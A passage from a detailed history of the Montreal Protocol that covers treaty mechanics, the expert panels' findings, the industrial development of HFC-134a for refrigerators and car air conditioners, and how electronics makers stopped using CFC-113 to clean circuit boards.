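| Substance | Potential | Use in 1986 (kilotonnes) | Weighted | Use after the cut (kilotonnes) | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
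| Total | | | 140 | | 70 |

If the country's electronics companies can easily clean their products without CFC-113, the country can stop using it entirely and cut CFC-12 by only 30 kilotonnes. If they can't, the country can keep using CFC-113 and cut CFC-12 by 70 kilotonnes instead. Governments therefore did not need to predict in 1987 which uses would have substitutes first. Each country could start with its easiest uses and leave the hardest until later, when more substitutes might exist.

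The European Community had easier cuts available than the United States. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a study for the US Department of Energy, pointed out that spray cans accounted for more than half of the Community's consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12. The Community could reach the 50% target for those two chemicals by ending that use. The United States had already banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978, so it had to make its cuts in harder uses such as refrigeration and foam.

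Even so, some American companies could move quickly. According to GAO, many members of the Foodservice & Packaging Institute pledged to stop using CFC-11 and CFC-12 in foam cups, plates and egg cartons by the end of 1988, because HCFC-22 was already on sale. The treaty did not list HCFCs, so replacing a tonne of CFC-12 with a tonne of HCFC-22 cut a country's total by a whole tonne, although HCFC-22 still did some damage to the ozone layer.

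The basket becomes less useful as the limit gets stricter. At London's 15% step, the country in the example would have a level of 21, which it could reserve for the CFC-12 uses that were hardest to replace. At zero it has nothing to allocate, so every remaining use needs a substitute, a supply of old or recycled CFC, or an exemption. By moving from halving CFC use to ending it, governments extended their promise from the easiest half of the market to every use, including those with no known replacement. The exemption they added in Copenhagen restored some of the flexibility they had lost by going to zero.

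### Ratification, trade and aid

Before building a new plant, a company had to believe that the limits would last and would apply to its competitors too. The treaty gave it several reasons to believe both.

The treaty could take effect only once at least eleven countries had ratified it, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, so no government would have to restrict its own industry while most of the market remained unregulated. More than eleven countries had ratified by the end of November 1988, including the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, but the European Community and most of its members did so only on 16 December, sixteen days before the planned start. The treaty could hardly have reached two-thirds without the Community, which used about 259,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, by the figures in McDonald, when the companies that reported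 to the industry's trade association made about 749,000 tonnes worldwide. The treaty also allowed no reservations, so governments could not join and opt out of the parts they disliked.

Restrictions on trade made it costly to stay out:

- From January 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members.
- From January 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export these substances to non-members. Developed countries still could, but those exports no longer reduced their consumption. A country that made 100 kilotonnes and sold 20 to a non-member had a consumption of 80 before that date and 100 after it.
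- Within three years of the treaty taking effect, members had to list products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A year after the list became effective, they had to ban imports of those products from non-members, unless they had objected to the list.
- Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with CFCs but no longer containing any. McDonald's examples were televisions, video recorders and computers.

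These rules prevented companies from moving CFC production to a country outside the treaty and selling the output back to members. A factory there would lose most of its potential export market. Members could exempt a country that had not joined if it showed that it complied anyway.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of trade restrictions worked. In November 1987, two months after the Montreal meeting, Taiwan removed eight CFCs from a list of chemicals it was encouraging its companies to make. But McDonald adds that one of those companies, Formosa Plastics, still planned to begin production in 1989. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) judges the restrictions a significant incentive for countries to join and comply.

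Direct enforcement was weaker. The 1987 text included no penalties for breaking the limits and left governments to work out a procedure later, which took several years. Countries reported their own production and trade, and UNEP kept the figures confidential. Under the eventual procedure, a committee of ten countries named those out of compliance and helped them catch up.

A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year could delay each step by ten years, as long as it stayed below that amount. This was fair to countries that had contributed little to the problem, but it also allowed their use to grow a lot. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people at the end of the 1980s, so the rule would have allowed them up to 570,000 tonnes a year, about 70% of all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that reporting companies made in 1987. Both countries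 used far less than that, but they wanted more refrigerators, and neither had joined the Protocol.

They were also waiting to see what help they would get. In 1987 developed countries had promised only to "facilitate" aid and access to new technology, without naming an amount or an institution to provide it. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, with an initial budget of $240 million, to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. If a refrigerator factory had to buy new equipment to stop using CFC-12, the fund could pay the extra cost. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund. Decisions need a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control it alone.

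China and India joined after London. The Stimson Center gives the fund much of the credit for attracting China. India had also worried about depending on foreign companies for technology. By November 2023, donors had contributed about $5 billion, and the fund had budgeted nearly $1 billion more for 2024 to 2026. Governments had agreed on limits in 1987 but didn't settle who would pay for developing countries' share until 1990.

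### Tightening the treaty by vote

Governments wrote the Montreal limits expecting to revise them. They had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. If the reports showed that the limits were too weak, governments could tighten them through an "adjustment":

1. The secretariat sends a proposal to all members at least six months before they meet.
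2. Members try to agree by consensus.
3. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, provided that they represent at least half of members' total consumption of the substances.
4. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

An adjustment can change the limits only for substances already on the list. Adding a substance or a new duty takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting's adjustment, which set the new CFC and halon dates, took effect in just over eight months. Its amendment, which created the fund and added other chemicals, took effect on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting. Only 65 members had ratified the amendment by the end of July 1993, according to the United Nations (1993).

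The voting rules made it easier to tighten the treaty than to weaken it. Under the 1987 terms, governments could cancel the 50% cut before it took effect, but only by a vote of two-thirds of members representing two-thirds of consumption. The United States and the European Community each accounted for about a third of world consumption, so either could probably have blocked a cancellation. Members representing half of consumption, however, could impose deeper cuts. A company planning for a 50% limit therefore had to consider that the limit might soon be zero.

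Members have used this power often. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, beginning with London. Members have also amended the treaty five times over the same period.

The review cycle began in October 1988, before the treaty took effect, when a working group in The Hague set up the four panels to report in 1989. Without waiting for the results, the European Community decided in March 1989 to end its use of the five CFCs by 2000, and Bush made his conditional promise the following day. Two months later, at the first meeting of the treaty's members in Helsinki, governments declared that they would phase out CFCs "as soon as possible but not later than the year 2000". The declaration was not binding, and it gave governments a year to find out whether experts thought the date was possible before they turned it into law.

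### What the expert panels found in 1989

UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (25 July 1989) combines the panels' findings. The scientists concluded that the Montreal limits were much too weak. The atmosphere contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and the Antarctic hole had appeared when the level was 1.5 to 2. To close the hole, countries had to bring chlorine back to that range. The scientists calculated the effect of different controls by 2050, assuming that every country complied.

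| Controls | Chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) |
| --- | --- |
| Montreal limits as signed | about 8 |
| CFC phase-out by 2000 | about 6 |
| The same, with a freeze on methyl chloroform | about 4.5 |
| CFC phase-out, with methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride also phased out | about 3.5 |
| The same, with fewer HCFCs as substitutes, and less harmful ones | slightly below the 1989 level |

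Methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride are solvents that also carry chlorine into the stratosphere. Governments added both to the treaty in London because the calculations showed that chlorine would still double if only CFC use ended. Each further year of CFC emissions at the existing rate would also add about five years to the time needed to get chlorine below 2 parts per billion. In August 1988 the EPA had projected that the Montreal limits would keep ozone loss to 1.9% by 2075. A year later, the panel expected those limits to allow losses of 7 to 11% at high latitudes by 2050, or somewhat less after allowing for carbon dioxide, which slows ozone destruction by cooling the upper atmosphere.

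The technology panel had to say whether a phase-out was possible. It had 110 experts from 22 countries, many of them from industry because much of the new technology had not yet appeared in scientific journals. They judged the world could cut its use of the five CFCs by 95 to 98% by 2000. The remaining CFCs would mainly be used to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners, especially in cars, and for a few small uses such as medical inhalers. The panel expected those uses to end within another five to ten years.

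The panel stated that its forecast assumed the HCFCs and HFCs then in testing would prove environmentally acceptable and reach the market. Final toxicity results were at least two years away. Like governments, several large companies took the risk of acting before then, and had begun building plants with their own money because the early results looked good. GAO reports that ICI planned to spend about $50 million on an American plant that would open by 1992, even though the company said safety tests would delay its substitutes for at least five years. The Japanese company Showa Denko aimed to make 5,000 tonnes of HFC-134a a year by July 1993, according to McDonald.

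How bad would it have been if the tests had failed? The panel expected HCFCs to take up to 30% of the CFC market by 2000 and HFCs another 10%. It expected the remaining 60% to go to other products and processes, such as cleaning circuit boards with water or packing food in something other than foam. So the new chemicals mattered for at most two-fifths of the market, and HCFC-22, which was already on sale, could cover part of that. But the shares were averages across very different uses. The panel thought a phase-out depended on HCFCs in insulating foam, refrigeration and hospital sterilisation, where failure would have left users with poor options. (For their calculations of chlorine, the scientists assumed that HCFCs would take half the market, which was a sensible precaution when the question was how much damage substitutes might do.)

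The panel was much more confident about the Montreal limits. It found that countries could cut CFC use by well over 50% with no new chemicals, and the economists thought cutting the first half would cost little or nothing on balance. Governments did not have this assessment in 1987, although the 1982 study of known methods and the experience with spray cans had suggested the same. In hindsight, the Montreal agreement mostly required companies to adopt existing technology. The London agreement was the first that governments could not meet without new technology, at least for some uses.

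Cost estimates for the second half of the cuts varied widely, and the economists warned that the last reductions might be very expensive. They expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs at first and to become available mostly after 1993. A phase-out in much less than ten years would cost substantially more, because companies would have to scrap equipment early and might rush into worse technology, such as refrigerators that used more electricity. They still thought the benefits were "undoubtedly much greater" than the costs, though they admitted that nobody could reliably value the benefits. A UNEP summary of the economic work gives 10 to 15 years for a full phase-out, ending between 1999 and 2004, which is slightly more cautious than the technology panel's headline figure.

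It was also unclear who would decide whether a substitute was safe. In the United States, the EPA had to review new chemicals, but most of the leading candidates counted as existing chemicals, so anyone could sell them in any amount without a review. The EPA preferred to ask companies for their test results rather than require them, although an earlier voluntary request had produced incomplete data. GAO recommended that the EPA use its legal powers to require the results. GAO also noted a tension between eliminating CFCs quickly and first making sure that the replacements were safe. The EPA planned to resolve this tension one chemical at a time.

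UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) records that government delegates met in Nairobi in August and September 1989 and began turning the panels' findings into proposals for London. European makers of spray cans had agreed to cut their CFC use by 90% by the end of 1990 and were on course to do it. Because one large use had almost gone, governments could more easily consider stricter limits. When they adopted the phase-out in June 1990, the last toxicity results were still at least a year away by the panel's estimate. They also wrote into the treaty a 1992 review of the schedule "with the objective of accelerating" it, before they knew whether the existing schedule was achievable.

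### Bringing the deadline forward to 1996

For the 1992 review, governments asked the panels to compare the toxicity, flammability, energy efficiency and availability of the substitutes, according to UNEP. More than 240 experts from 38 countries served on the technical and economic committees, which estimated how soon each use could end, as UNEP (1991) describes. They had far more evidence than their predecessors in 1989. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, according to figures in Falkner, and almost all the big electronics companies had committed to giving it up by 1995. The trend was less encouraging in refrigeration and air conditioning, where the use of ozone-depleting substances had risen from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

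The new deadline also had scientific and political causes. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* attributes it to reports that ozone was disappearing faster than before. Miro and Cox, in *Montreal Protocol revised in Copenhagen*, written for the American refrigeration and air-conditioning industry, note that the deadline matched the one Bush had already set for the United States. American companies already had to phase out CFCs by then, so they had reason to want their foreign competitors to do the same.

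Governments made the change by adjustment, as UNEP's *Decision IV/2* confirms, so it bound all members without a new round of ratification. Companies had little more than three years' notice of the new date. The phase-out now had to be complete within six and a half years of the 1989 report, although the economists had warned then that a phase-out in much less than ten years would raise costs.

The deadline applied to making and importing new CFCs, not to using existing ones. Owners of old refrigerators and cars could keep running them after 1996 and refill them with recycled or stockpiled CFC-12 while supplies lasted.

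## Refrigerators and car air conditioners: a new chemical had to be made

The main replacement for CFC-12 in new refrigerators and car air conditioners was HFC-134a, which does not burn, contains no chlorine and boils at about −26°C, close to CFC-12's −30°C. In 1985 it existed only in laboratories. Producers had to work out how to make it in bulk and show that it was safe to breathe. Engineers had to find an oil that would mix with it, then redesign compressors and seals to suit.

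### Making the gas

Chemists can make HFC-134a from trichloroethylene, a common industrial solvent, by using hydrogen fluoride to replace its chlorine with fluorine. *Process for the preparation of 1,1,1,2-tetra-fluoroethane* (1991), a patent application first filed in Britain in March 1990, describes a two-stage process:

1. CHCl=CCl₂ + 3 HF → CF₃CH₂Cl + 2 HCl
2. CF₃CH₂Cl + HF → CF₃CH₂F + HCl

The first stage produces HCFC-133a, which still has one chlorine atom. That atom is hard to remove because the second reaction stops well before it has used up all the HCFC-133a, so a factory has to separate the leftovers and send them through again. Much of the progress came from better catalysts. *The chemistry of fluorinated products* (Bonnet, 2006) credits them with giving producers access to a wide range of HFCs.

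In September 1988, DuPont approved a plant costing more than $25 million to make HFC-134a in million-pound (about 450-tonne) quantities by 1990, two years earlier than planned. It had still not settled on a process in October, when its representative, C.A. McCain, told a workshop in The Hague that the company had many routes to explore and would be working on them through 1990. McCain called the plant a significant financial risk because results from toxicity screens and customers' trials would arrive only just before it opened, according to UNEP's *Executive Summaries of the Presentations* (1988). By comparison, DuPont said it had spent $30 million on substitutes up to the end of 1987.

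DuPont expected restructuring its American plants to cost more than $1 billion. Managers sometimes talked of leaving the business, according to the German refrigeration magazine Die Kälte. Its article credits ethical concerns with keeping DuPont in the market, though the prospect of selling more expensive gases must have helped.

Chemical producers did not want to build plants without buyers, and manufacturers could not redesign their products for a gas that nobody made. Before regulators had approved HFC-134a or anyone was producing it commercially, carmakers helped break this deadlock by jointly announcing that they would adopt it as soon as it was available. Andersen and colleagues write that this gave producers the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it. Andersen worked on industry partnerships at the EPA, so he may overrate such pledges, but this one covered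 a very large market, since about 90 to 95% of American cars had air conditioning by 1988.

ICI moved at about the same speed as DuPont. It began its programme in 1987 and opened an HFC-134a plant at Runcorn in England by the end of 1990, according to Lee-Mortimer's *Meeting the Challenge* (1994).

### Toxicity tests shared by rivals

Testing a new compound for toxicity normally took at least six or seven years. G. Rush of the American producer Allied-Signal told the Hague workshop that the industry hoped to finish within five years by sharing the work. Most of the world's large CFC producers had joined the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing, which began with HFC-134a and with HCFC-123, a replacement for CFC-11. A second group tested HCFC-141b, intended mainly for foam.

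Each compound could need twenty or more studies. Scientists began with brief exposures and tests for genetic damage, which they expected to finish in 1989. They then had to study longer exposures and effects on unborn animals. The cancer studies would take another three and a half to four years. More money could not shorten the schedule much further, because the results of each phase determined what the next should examine.

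Rival producers could cooperate on toxicity because they all needed to know the same things about the same molecules, but they still competed over how to manufacture them. Producers also founded the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), which studied what happened to the new compounds in the atmosphere. Andersen and colleagues add that joint testing by respected scientists helped persuade regulators worldwide more quickly.

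DuPont expected the final toxicity results for HFC-134a in 1992 or 1993, but manufacturers began selling cars with it in 1991. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) shows that in November of that year the treaty's expert panels still listed acceptable toxicity results as a condition for an early phase-out. The industry was taking a real risk, since a promising solvent had failed its animal tests in 1988. HFC-134a passed, and drug companies later used it as a propellant in asthma inhalers.

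### Oil, seals and compressors

A compressor needs oil, and some of that oil travels around the cooling circuit with the refrigerant. CFC-12 dissolves ordinary mineral oil and carries it back to the compressor. HFC-134a hardly dissolves it, so the oil can collect in the cold parts of the circuit and leave the compressor short of lubrication.

This was still the main technical problem in 1991. *International Research into Chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) Alternatives* (Marseille, Shankle and Thurman, 1992) reports a survey that year of researchers outside the United States, in which 81 of the 131 people contacted replied. More than a third of the respondents named HFC-134a as the most promising alternative, four times as many as named HCFC-22. Nearly half had started their research three to five years earlier, around the time the treaty was negotiated and signed.

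Engineers solved the problem with synthetic oils, mostly polyalkylene glycols in cars and polyol esters in refrigerators. Both absorb moisture readily, so factories had to keep components drier than before. Some of the rubber in CFC-12 systems was unsuitable for the new gas and oils. Suppliers changed the seals and lined the hoses to stop the gas from seeping out, and carmakers worked together to test materials and lubricants. The industry's research institute was still studying these materials and lubricants in April 1993, when Calm (1993) compiled information for engineers in the *ARTI Refrigerant Database*.

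Car air conditioners leaked partly because the engine drove the compressor with a belt, so the compressor's turning shaft had to pass through a seal. General Electric and the Japanese compressor maker Sanden tested a sealed electric compressor that needed no shaft seal or rubber hoses. In an unmodified car, it could draw up to 1.6 times the power of an ordinary system. Better insulation and a larger condenser cut the excess to 20%, but that meant redesigning the car as well as its air conditioner. Carmakers kept the belt and improved the seals and hoses.

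Early tests also showed that HFC-134a made small refrigeration equipment 5 to 6% less efficient. The loss mattered because refrigerators run for many years, and burning more fuel to power them would warm the climate. According to UNEP, manufacturers reported by late 1991 that designs optimised for the replacement refrigerants were at least as efficient as the old ones. The early tests had compared the new gas with machines that engineers had spent decades adapting to CFC-12.

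### What public research contributed

In May 1989 Arnold Braswell, head of the American air-conditioning industry's trade association, told Congress that redesigning and field-testing equipment normally took five to ten years after a refrigerant became available. *Economic Assessment of the NIST Alternative Refrigerants Research Program* (Shedlick, Link and Scott, 1998) cites his testimony and evaluates research that helped manufacturers work faster. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, measured how candidate refrigerants behaved at different temperatures and pressures. Engineers needed these data to size a compressor and predict how much electricity it would use.

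NIST first looked at alternative refrigerants in 1982 and set up a formal programme in 1987. On 24 March 1988, the day DuPont announced its phase-out, Joe Steed wrote to the EPA to support NIST's involvement. He said NIST's results would become the industry standard and be available to everyone. In January 1990 NIST released REFPROP, a program that calculates the properties of refrigerants and their mixtures. By 1996 it covered 41 pure refrigerants, and mixtures of up to five components, and NIST had sold more than 500 copies.

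Shedlick and colleagues evaluated the programme for NIST by interviewing five refrigerant producers and six equipment makers. They asked each company how many extra years of staff time it would have needed to reach the same technical level without NIST. They priced that time, added any equipment the company would have had to buy, and compared the total with what NIST and other funders had spent.

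| | 1987–1988 | 1989–1993 | 1994–1996 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research spending counted | $0.1 million | $3.1 million | Excluded |
| Costs that companies avoided | None counted | $9.4 million | $3.2 million |

After discounting later amounts, the evaluators found that benefits were 3.9 times costs. They also calculated an internal rate of return of 433%. This is the discount rate *i* at which benefits and costs balance:

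sum over all years *t* of (benefitₜ − costₜ) / (1 + *i*)ᵗ = 0

The rate is so high mainly because NIST had spent only about $143,000 by the end of 1988, while the companies reported savings of $2.1 million in 1989 alone. It would be lower if the evaluators had counted the exploratory work that began in 1982, so the ratio of benefits to costs is more informative. The evaluators also left out $3.4 million of spending from 1994 to 1996 because companies had not yet had time to benefit from it. Including that money would cut the ratio to about 1.9 before discounting.

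The companies had to guess what they would have done without NIST, since all of them had used its data. But the evaluators did not count energy savings or benefits to companies they had not interviewed. NIST probably saved the industry much duplicated work, but companies paid for most of the transition themselves, and $12.6 million over eight years was small compared with the $1 billion that DuPont alone expected to invest.

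### How close the five-year estimate came

DuPont's September 1986 estimate of about five years implied that substitutes would be ready around the autumn of 1991.

| Step | Date | Years after the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producers organise joint toxicity testing | Within months of September 1987 | Just over 1 |
| DuPont approves its HFC-134a plant | September 1988 | 2 |
| ICI opens its Runcorn plant | By the end of 1990 | About 4 |
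| First cars with HFC-134a go on sale | 1991 | About 5 |
| First refrigerators with HFC-134a go on sale | 1992, as planned in late 1991 | About 6 |
| Long-term toxicity tests finish | 1992–1993, as expected in 1988 | 6 to 7 |
| Developed countries complete the switch in new equipment | By 1995, as expected in late 1991 | Up to 9 |

DuPont's five-year estimate was almost exactly right for the first sales. If the five years are counted from September 1987, when the treaty first gave companies an incentive to develop a substitute, the first cars with HFC-134a arrived about a year early. In 1988, Lambert Kuijpers, a refrigeration engineer at Philips, did not expect full use of HFC-134a before 1994 or 1995.

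Mass production took longer. AFEAS's *HFC-134a Production and release data* shows that reporting companies made only 200 tonnes of HFC-134a in 1990 and 2,200 tonnes in 1991. Output reached 26,500 tonnes in 1993 and 73,800 tonnes in 1995, the last year before developed countries had to stop making CFCs for most uses. The 1991 output was far too small to supply every new car and refrigerator, so anyone who took "five years" in 1986 to mean a full supply by then would have been wrong.

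The companies saved time by working in parallel on steps they would normally have done one after another. DuPont approved a plant before it had finished developing the process, and carmakers redesigned their systems before the last toxicity results were in. If HFC-134a had failed those tests, the companies would have lost much of the money they had spent. The industry had some alternatives. For example, DuPont developed both HCFC-123 and HCFC-141b for foam in case either proved too toxic.

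Refrigerator makers had reasons to move more slowly than carmakers. Customers expected refrigerators to run for years without repair, so new components needed long reliability tests. HCFC-22 was already on sale, but Kuijpers warned that switching to it and later to HFC-134a would require two redesigns. A manufacturer could reasonably wait for HFC-134a, especially since nobody knew how long governments would allow HCFC-22.

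Refrigerators also contained CFC-11 in their insulating foam. Across the industry, the amount was about equal to the CFC-12 in the cooling circuits. HCFC-123, a possible replacement for CFC-11, seemed to make the insulation 10 to 15% less effective. A manufacturer could therefore replace the CFC-12 successfully and still end up with a refrigerator that used more electricity.

It is less clear that household refrigerators needed a new chemical. Engineers at The Hague were already discussing butane and propane, which are flammable but less dangerous in a sealed circuit that holds very little gas. According to the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, isobutane (a form of butane) and HFC-134a later became the two main refrigerants in new household models. The case for a new chemical was stronger for cars, because their belt-driven compressors leaked and a collision could release the gas.

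### Why buyers could bear the higher price

A refrigerator holds only 50 to 250 grams of the gas, according to the IPCC, so even a large increase in the gas's price would have added little to the price of the refrigerator. The treaty's economists forecast that the gas would cost up to five times the 1987 price of CFCs, which would have added at most $1.75 per refrigerator. Ten times the old price would have added less than $4. A car air conditioner holds roughly a kilogram, so five times the old price would have added about $7 to the cost of the car.

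Redesigning equipment and changing factories cost much more than the gas. But manufacturers could spread those costs over millions of products. Once every company had to switch, buyers could not avoid the costs by choosing another brand. The price of the gas mattered more for large cooling systems, which hold far more of it and lose much of it through leaks.

American taxes also narrowed the price gap. Stanton-Hoyle and Tseng write in *Understanding the CFC Challenge in a Changing World*, a guide for building owners, that by 1992 the federal tax had added $1.67 a pound ($3.68 a kilogram) to the price of CFC refrigerants. The tax alone was more than double what CFCs had cost in 1987. If the pre-tax price had not changed, a kilogram would have cost about $5.00 to $5.40 with the tax, well within the range that experts had predicted for substitutes. Stanton-Hoyle and Tseng expected HCFC-123 to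 cost the same as CFC-11 by the beginning of 1993, because HCFC-123 was getting cheaper while the tax on CFC-11 kept rising.

### Equipment already in use

Owners of existing machines could not simply fill them with HFC-134a, because the old oil would not mix with it and some seals might fail. According to UNEP, world use of CFC refrigerants fell by only 7% between 1986 and 1991, compared with 58% for spray-can propellants and 41% for cleaning agents.

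The treaty's technology panel had anticipated this in 1989. Refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps accounted for a quarter of the world's use of controlled CFCs. Designers could already avoid CFCs in many kinds of new equipment, but UNEP reported that the panel thought replacing all the old equipment might take 15 to 20 years. Household refrigerators used only about 1% of the world's CFCs, not counting their insulation, and rarely needed refilling. Refilling American car air conditioners took an estimated 42,000 tonnes in 1986, about four times what household refrigerators used worldwide.

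Akzo, a Dutch chemical company, offered a drop-in substitute that mixed CFC-12 with dimethyl ether. It cut CFC emissions by more than 20%, but it was still mostly CFC-12. It could not go through the same recycling equipment as pure CFC-12, so Kuijpers feared that people would release it into the air when they repaired or scrapped a machine.

Better maintenance had more potential. In large refrigeration systems, only about a third of the CFCs filled new equipment, while the rest replaced gas lost through leaks and servicing. Experts thought operators could easily reduce emissions by up to 40%. Yet in 1988, Americans recycled less than 1% of these refrigerants, partly because new gas was cheap.

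At a conference that January, the EPA, carmakers, equipment suppliers and environmental groups began a project to recycle CFC-12 from car air conditioners. Mechanics needed a machine that could remove the gas and clean it well enough to reuse. Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, checked the equipment, and carmakers agreed to accept recycled gas in warranty repairs. Carmakers also bought machines in bulk and required their dealers to use them. Andersen and colleagues report that companies sold more than $2 billion of this equipment within a year.

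Taxes raised the price of new CFCs, which made recycling more attractive, and from July 1992 American law banned mechanics from deliberately releasing CFCs. A mechanic could filter the gas and put it back in a machine, or send contaminated gas to a specialist plant, which would purify it and test it against the standards for new refrigerant.

Recycling could not supply everyone after production ended, so some owners would need a retrofit. A mechanic had to remove the CFC-12 and most of the old oil, replace any unsuitable parts, and add new oil and refrigerant. In late 1991, engineers were still testing ways to do this. UNEP's panels warned that ending CFC production in 1997 instead of 2000 could cost several billion dollars more in refrigeration and air conditioning. Retrofitting cars in the United States and Japan might account for up to half of the extra cost. The panels expected a date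 before 1997 to be disproportionately expensive, but governments chose 1996.

Once production stopped, owners who could not get recycled or stockpiled CFC-12 could legally pay for a retrofit or replace the machine. Some bought smuggled refrigerant instead. The panels expected most cars with CFC air conditioners to be off the road, or no longer worth servicing, by 2005.

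## Electronics cleaning: users stopped needing the chemical

Refrigerator makers and carmakers waited for chemical companies to supply a new gas. Electronics companies expected to wait for a new solvent too, but within a few years most of the large ones found they could do without one.

Electronics manufacturers used the solvent CFC-113 to clean circuit boards after soldering. Solder does not stick to tarnished metal, so a manufacturer attaching chips to a board first applies flux, a chemical that strips off the tarnish. The traditional flux contained rosin from pine sap and left a residue that could corrode the board or let current leak between contacts. *Restrictions on the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons for Cleaning Soldered PCBs* (Lea, 1988) reports that manufacturers removed this residue from almost all soldered boards with CFC-113. The solvent was stable and fairly safe to breathe, and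 it left almost nothing behind. *Cleaning and Cleanliness Test Program Phase 1 Test Results* (1989), from IPC, the trade association for circuit-board makers, estimates that this cleaning used about 35% of the 150 million pounds (68,000 tonnes) of CFC-113 that American companies produced in 1986.

Many companies had only recently started using CFC-113. The electronics and aerospace industries had adopted it while cutting back on trichloroethylene, a solvent that causes cancer (Siegel 1992, *Operation Ozone Shield*). By 1985 CFC-113 made up 12% of American CFC use, and its use was growing 1.5 times as fast as that of the other main CFCs.

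### How specifications locked it in

Siegel wrote for an environmental campaign, the National Toxics Campaign Fund, but he took much of his evidence from the Pentagon. About 500 military and federal specifications directly required CFCs, halons or chlorinated solvents. Contractors could not meet another 9,000 or so without using ozone-depleting chemicals somewhere in the process. The Pentagon estimated that the armed forces and their suppliers accounted for nearly half of American CFC-113 use in 1986.

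Military rules also governed many products made for civilians. William Parker, the Pentagon's top environmental official, said in 1988 that the rules had become "the de facto world standard" for making electronics. Companies often built their entire product line to military specifications in case the military wanted some of it, and civilian customers took the specifications as a mark of quality. In 1991 a scientist at Bell Labs estimated that half of all electronics products were made to military specifications, because many manufacturers had no quality standards of their own.

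A manufacturer could therefore find a better process and be unable to use it. Kenyon, in *Managing the Transition on a Global Scale*, gives an example from the mid-1980s. Westinghouse developed a soldering process that produced the most reliable joints in a Pentagon programme for high-speed chips. The process used a special synthetic flux that did not comply with the military specification, so nobody adopted it. (Westinghouse still cleaned those boards with a CFC solvent, so the process would not have ended the use of CFCs.)

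According to Falkner, electronics companies at first argued that CFC-113 was essential, left the search for a replacement to the chemical industry and hoped that governments would allow a slow phase-out. Chemical companies warned that CFC-113 would be much harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12.

### Water, terpenes and no-clean soldering

Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, used about a million kilograms of CFC-113 a year. At the Hague workshop in October 1988, its representative said the company would halve its use within three years and then eliminate it as soon as possible. UNEP's summary lists four approaches: washing with water, washing with terpenes, using fluxes that left little residue, and trying other solvents. The company had also saved money by wasting less CFC-113.

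Washing with water meant changing the flux as well as the cleaner. Rosin does not dissolve in water, so manufacturers switched to water-soluble fluxes and washed the boards in hot water, sometimes with detergent. They then had to dry the boards and treat the waste water.

Terpenes are oily liquids found in citrus peel and pine trees. They dissolve rosin flux, so a manufacturer could keep using it, clean the board with a terpene and rinse it with water. In 1988 AT&T, the American telephone company, and Petroferm, a small chemical company, announced that such a product could replace CFC-113 for cleaning circuit boards. But terpenes are flammable, so factories needed new equipment to handle them safely.

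The third method, no-clean soldering, left so little residue that nobody had to remove it. Kenyon describes a family of fluxes from the mid-1980s that contained only 2 to 4% solids, mostly organic acids that soldering used up almost completely. They required much more careful control than rosin, and some users had to test the acid content every 15 minutes when making complex boards. Manufacturers had been applying flux as a foam, but the foaming additives left too much residue. An AT&T team solved this problem with an ultrasonic sprayer that precisely controlled how much flux reached the board. Andersen and colleagues recount that engineers at Ford's São Paulo factory contributed the idea of a less corrosive flux made from local plants.

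No-clean soldering did not suit every product. Some radio-frequency circuits, for example, still needed cleaning. Where it worked, it saved energy and money by removing a step from production, according to *Evaluation of a no-clean soldering process*, Iman's 1992 report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

Low-solids fluxes existed before the treaty, but most companies that could have used them kept washing their boards. Kenyon, who worked for DuPont's electronics business, writes that the accelerating phase-out made many manufacturers think carefully for the first time about whether their products needed cleaning. The environmental writer Donella Meadows writes that CFCs were so cheap and easy to use that some factories cleaned boards more often than necessary.

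### Testing the alternatives

A supplier to the Pentagon could not change its process just because its own engineers were satisfied. In 1988 Stephen Andersen of the EPA brought together military officials, contractors, commercial manufacturers, suppliers and IPC to test the alternatives, as IPC's *Cleaning and Cleanliness Testing Program Test Results* (1994) describes. The programme had three phases:

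1. Laboratories measured how well existing CFC-113 processes cleaned boards, to give everyone a benchmark. IPC names the Naval Avionics Center as one of the laboratories that did this work. It published the results in October 1989.
2. They tested other cleaners, including hydrocarbon mixtures that manufacturers could rinse off with water.
3. They tested low-solids fluxes and solder pastes. IPC published these results in November 1994.

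A benchmark let the Pentagon specify how clean a board had to be instead of which solvent to use. Experts also combined military, national and company rules on soldering materials into three joint standards, one each for fluxes, pastes and solder alloys.

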